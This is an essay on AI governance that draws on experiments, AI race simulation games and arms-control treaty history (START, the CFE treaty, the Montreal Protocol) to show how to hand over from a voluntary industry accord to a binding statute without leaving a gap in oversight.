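A voluntary promise can prevent a law from being passed by persuading people that the law is unnecessary. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials, reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). All three groups became less inclined to seek stricter environmental regulation when they learned that companies had taken modest voluntary steps. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

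These experiments bear more directly on AI policy than the public goods games do, because some of the participants were officials and the question was about regulation. If the result carries over, the White House accord should weaken support for a binding law, but less than if Microsoft and Amazon had signed. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read about a company's promise, and an AI accident could change those opinions quickly.

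Telling people how little a mild measure achieves may keep it from reducing support for a stronger one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019) that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could instead choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. Support recovered when the researchers made the tax seem less costly and disclosed how little the milder measure would achieve. The participants in one of their six experiments were people involved in policymaking.

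Officials may also be better at restraint than students. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues compared experienced American policymakers with university students. They found some evidence that the policymakers were better at anticipating what others would do and more patient, which makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated game. But a patient official may still face an election in a few months, and an executive may answer to investors who want results this quarter.

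### AI races played as games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, three researchers ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Teams usually played the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they chose policies, in public or in secret, and divided their research effort among projects. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what usually happened but doesn't give exact counts.

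When research was public, the companies almost always raced. In most games the governments competed by backing companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. After an agreement, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

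Players did best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and added strict verification. Agreements between the governments worked better if they guaranteed that each could keep its own political system whichever side came first. Talks in the final turns usually failed. The game had American elections every four simulated years, and when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, trust and existing agreements usually suffered. This may reflect the players' expectations more than how presidents behave, since even American players found it hard to switch between the two parties. After the actual change of president in 2025, the new administration ended Biden's order on AI testing but later agreed to a dialogue with Beijing.

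In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a milder response, in which a careful developer can slow down a careless one but also slows itself. If carelessness makes development 50% faster and the prize for winning is large, developers in the model tend to become careless when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off with safe development. A penalty strong enough to stop the careless developer can make safe development prevail throughout that range.

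Below 33%, fast development would be better for everyone, so the same penalty would hold back useful work. Han and colleagues find that rewarding careful developers avoids this problem. Copying a rival's last move helps in the repeated game between two developers but not in their model, because the final prize outweighs what a developer can lose along the way.

How often teams raced in Intelligence Rising is weak evidence of what real governments would do. The game's designers set out to portray a race and gave the teams conditions for winning it. Three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and interpreted the results, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players worked on AI or were training to do so, but most were young, highly educated and from Europe or North America.

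Even though the players knew the risks, no team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI ever chose to wait because of safety concerns, although facilitators almost always offered the chance. OpenAI did halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026, but it was giving up less than the players would have, since it could still release the model later and the teams were one move from winning.

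## Replacing an agreement without leaving a gap

The experimenters who removed a rule did not replace it. Governments usually mean to have a successor agreement ready, but negotiations run late, legislatures refuse to ratify, and the old agreement may expire in the meantime. Treaty law helps settle which of two agreements applies when both exist, but it does not provide a replacement when there is none.

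### What treaty law provides

The general rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They apply to written agreements between states, mostly where a treaty has no rule of its own. The United States has never ratified the Convention but treats many of its rules as binding customary law.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, as the treaty's own terms allow or at any time if all the parties agree. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and Article 56 then requires 12 months' notice. Arms control treaties often set shorter periods. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2010), known as New START, allowed either side to leave three months after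 giving notice, provided it named the "extraordinary events" that had put its supreme interests at risk.

Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later treaty on the same subject can end an earlier one if all the parties to the earlier treaty conclude it. The earlier treaty ends if the parties intended the later one to govern the matter, or if the two are too incompatible to apply at the same time. If the earlier treaty survives, under Article 30 its provisions apply only to the extent that they are compatible with the later one.

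Suppose countries A, B and C have agreed to report AI accidents to one another within three days, and all three then sign a new treaty with a limit of 15 days. A country can obey both by reporting within three days, so a lawyer could argue that the old limit survives. But if the three meant the new treaty to replace the old one, the limit is now 15 days. If only A and B sign the new treaty, each still owes C a report within three days. One sentence in the new treaty would settle whether it replaces the old one, and without it there may be nobody to decide. According to *Article 30. Application of successive treaties relating to the same subject matter*, a chapter in a commentary on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, conflicts between treaties are harder to resolve than conflicts between national laws because international law has no central legislator and no full ranking of its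 rules.

Article 70 frees the parties from performing a treaty once it has ended, but leaves intact the rights and obligations that performance had already created. A party whose report was overdue when the treaty ended therefore probably still owes it, but no party has to report later accidents. States can avoid this gap by applying a new treaty provisionally before they ratify it, as Article 25 allows. None of these articles covers the White House accord, which is not an agreement between states.

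### Fourteen months between two START treaties

START I expired on 5 December 2009, 15 years after it took effect. The parties had to meet at least a year before that date to consider an extension, which could only be for five years. Neither the United States nor Russia wanted one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. The treaty attributed warheads to empty American silos and to submarines that no longer carried nuclear missiles. Under its rules the United States had 5,916 warheads in July 2009, but it declared only 2,126 under SORT, the 2002 treaty. Russia wanted to put three warheads on its new RS-24 missile, the Yars, and START I would have allowed only one. An extension of any other length, such as two years, would have required an amendment approved by five legislatures, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were also parties.

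Formal talks on New START began in April 2009. Negotiators also tried to agree on a legally binding "bridging mechanism" to keep some checks going until the new treaty took effect, but they ran out of time (The Washington Times, 2009). Obama and Medvedev instead promised to keep working together "in the spirit of the START Treaty" (The White House, *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America*, 2009).

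Inspections stopped anyway. American monitors left the factory at Votkinsk, where they had counted every missile coming off the assembly line for 15 years. For the next 14 months neither side inspected the other's bases, and the regular exchange of data ended. Inspections could not easily have continued on goodwill alone because Russian law, as the Congressional Research Service notes, allowed foreigners into sensitive nuclear sites only under a legally binding agreement.

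The limits on weapons were hardly firmer. SORT remained in force, but it only required each side to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia used some of this freedom by deploying three RS-24s in early 2010 and three more that December. With three warheads each, those six missiles would have carried 12 more warheads than START I allowed. Press reports before START I expired had said that Russia planned to deploy the missile as soon as the treaty ended. The deployment broke no rule, since START I had ended and SORT set only an overall total. New START then listed the RS-24 as an existing type and counted the warheads actually on each missile, so Russia could keep several on each.

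There is no sign that either arsenal grew overall during the gap. On the day New START took effect, 5 February 2011, Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads by the new treaty's count, already under the limit of 1,550. But negotiators had finished the new treaty by late March 2010, and both presidents then needed their legislatures to approve it, which gave each a reason to avoid provoking the other for the rest of the gap. When New START expired in 2026, no talks on a successor were under way.

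### A successor that never took effect

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited non-nuclear weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The limits included 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft each for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 pieces of equipment. But the Warsaw Pact had dissolved in 1991, and when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, the treaty still counted their tanks with Russia's. That November the parties signed an adapted version, which set limits for individual countries instead of the two blocs.

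The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was to stay in force until every party had ratified the adapted version signed in 1999, which should have prevented any gap. Russia ratified the new version in 2004, but NATO's members refused to do so until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit where the new version was signed. In 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the old treaty, citing NATO's refusal and the American military presence in eastern Europe. It kept attending the treaty's consultative group until 2015 and withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023. In response, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty.

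The parties spent eight years under limits designed for an alliance that no longer existed, because one side would not ratify the replacement until a separate dispute was settled. Ratification might still not have kept Russia in the treaty, given its wars in Georgia and Ukraine.

### Tightening limits without a new ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, largely avoids leaving some parties on old terms while others move to new ones. Its parties can adjust the timetable for any chemical already on its list by a decision at one of their meetings. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, six months after the parties receive formal notice. Under the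 default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

The Montreal Protocol, as signed in 1987, required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. The old limit applied until the stricter one took effect, so there was no gap.

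The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure cannot add a chemical to the treaty's list of controlled substances. When the parties decided to limit HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, they needed a full amendment. They agreed on it in 2016, and the United States ratified it in 2022. The adjustments succeeded partly because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. A frontier developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model, so governments would find it harder to agree to tighten a limit on AI this way.

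### Design choices for a hand-over

The most direct way to avoid a gap is to end the old rule only when the new one takes effect. SORT, for example, terminated on the day New START entered into force, according to the Arms Control Association. But anyone who prefers the old rule, or wants a concession on something else, can then hold up the new one, as NATO's members did with the adapted treaty on conventional forces.

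A promise to keep observing the old limits until a new agreement takes effect can be made quickly and without legislative approval. Such a promise works better for limits than for inspections, because inspectors need legal permission to enter a site. Provisional application, which means applying a treaty before it enters into force, can supply that permission. New START's protocol had a part on provisional application, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, but inspections still had to wait until the treaty entered into force.

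Notice periods give the other parties time to respond, but seldom enough to negotiate a replacement. New START took 21 months from the first round of talks to entry into force, seven times its three-month notice period. Rivals also learn from the notice that the arrangement will end, which in the repeated game can be enough to start a race at once. Monitoring therefore needs to continue until the last day of the notice period.

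Whether a gap opens depends largely on what happens if the parties do nothing by an agreement's expiry date. START I and New START would each lapse unless the parties agreed to extend them, so a reluctant government could end either by doing nothing. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead required its members to choose, after 25 years, between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. They extended it indefinitely in 1995, and a member that wants to leave must give notice and state its reasons.

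A savings clause keeps part of an earlier rule or practice alive under a new one. New START forbade each side to transfer its long-range weapons to other countries but exempted existing cooperation, which let Britain go on using American Trident missiles. Such clauses fail when they are vague. In the FRONTIER Act, the word "new" leaves it unclear whether existing state laws on AI would survive.

Many replacements are unnecessary if an agreement includes a process for revising it, as the Montreal Protocol does. The parties must agree beforehand on what they may change without ratification. New START's consultative commission could change technical details but nothing that affected a party's substantive rights. Rivals with little trust are likely to allow about that much.

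### From the White House accord to a statute

The four layers of control in the White House accord may one day become law. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. The report would be due by around 1 February 2027, just after the last of the accord's current deadlines on 31 January.

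Suppose Congress then passes a statute, which the president signs on 1 July 2027. It gives companies six months to set up a safety team and a board committee, a year to publish their plans and standards, and 18 months to complete a first outside audit. The signatories have promised to keep the four layers whatever the law says, but nobody can enforce that promise, and a company could easily announce on 1 July that the statute has replaced the accord. The accord's dates below are real, and the statute's are invented.

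| Duty | Accord, from | Statute, from | Gap if the accord ends on 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 6 months |
| Board committee | 31 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 6 months |
| Published plan for controls | 31 December 2026 | 1 July 2028 | 12 months |
| Minimum company standards | 31 January 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 12 months |
| Outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 18 months |

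During those 18 months, a developer could dismiss its auditor and release a stronger model that no outsider had checked, without breaking the new statute. State laws would still apply, including Illinois's requirement for yearly audits from 2028. But if the statute barred states from setting stricter audit rules from the day of signing, the Illinois audits would never begin, and no American law would require an audit until 2029.

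Congress could close the gap by giving each duty its own hand-over date:

1. On 1 March 2027 a member introduces the bill, which makes that day its reference date.
2. On 1 July 2027 the president signs it. Every developer it covers must keep the safeguards it had publicly promised on the reference date until the matching federal duty begins. State laws stay in force.
3. On 1 January 2028 the federal duties on safety teams and board committees begin. The interim duty on those two matters ends the same day, as do any state rules on them that Congress wants to override.
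4. On 1 July 2028 the same happens for plans and standards.
5. On 1 January 2029 the first audit is due. A developer may part with its old auditor only after it has filed the results.

The reference date comes before the signing because companies could otherwise weaken their promises while Congress debated the bill. But the interim duty binds the companies that promised most and requires little of non-signatories such as Microsoft and Amazon, so companies that expected such a clause next time would promise less.

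A savings clause would also have to cover duties that arise before a hand-over but fall due after it. If incident reporting moved from New York to the federal government on 1 January 2028, a developer that learned of an incident on 30 December would have until 2 January to report it under New York's 72-hour rule, but the rule would no longer apply by then. The clause would keep the state duty in force for any incident the developer learned of before the change.

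Setting a fixed date for the old duty to end is also risky when the new one depends on regulations that an agency has yet to write. The Commerce Department never finished the reporting rule that Biden's 2023 order called for. If Congress leaves the details of audits to an agency, the old duty should end only when the agency's rule takes effect.

Congress would also need to decide how to treat models released during the transition. If the audit duty covered only models released after the transition, a developer could avoid it by releasing a model on 31 December 2028. The EU gave providers of models already on the market two extra years to comply but did not exempt those models permanently.

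### When continuing the old rule does harm

A rule that is easy to continue can stay in force after it stops making sense. By 2009 the United States had nearly three times as many warheads under START I's counting rules as under SORT's. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe still divided the continent between two alliances after one of them had dissolved. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American critics wanted arms control to fade away after START I. They argued that Russia's ageing force would shrink anyway and that the United States would do better to keep its freedom of action.

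Keeping an old agreement in force can also take away the pressure to negotiate a new one. Suppose that an outdated rule does the parties 1 unit of harm a month and having no rule does 3. A 14-month gap, like the one after START I, then does 42 units of harm. Keeping the old rule does less harm than that only if the successor arrives within 42 months, and Russia had waited about 97 months for the adapted treaty on conventional forces when it suspended the old one. But a gap does not always create urgency, because governments might lose interest in a new treaty if the absence of limits seemed to do no harm, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2010.

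Rules on AI could become outdated much faster. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, developers could match a model at the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations with only 10²⁵ after about three years and four months. The laws would not cover the new model. A regulator with a power like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure could lower the threshold every year, while Congress kept the power to create new duties. This would make a long continuation safer, but legislators would have to trust the regulator to set the threshold, and therefore to determine which companies the law covers.

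Another option is to limit how long the old rule can continue, but that only moves the risk of a gap to a later date. Negotiators could instead keep the old rule in force until a new one replaces it, so that its defects push both sides to agree. In 2009 Russia and the United States both disliked START I, but they lost little by letting it expire, so their dislike did not help keep its limits in place while they negotiated. If it had bound them until New START took effect, Russia would have had to keep the RS-24 to one warhead and the United States would have had to go on counting empty silos, giving both a reason to hurry. The risk is that a government under such pressure leaves the agreement, as Russia left the treaty on conventional forces.
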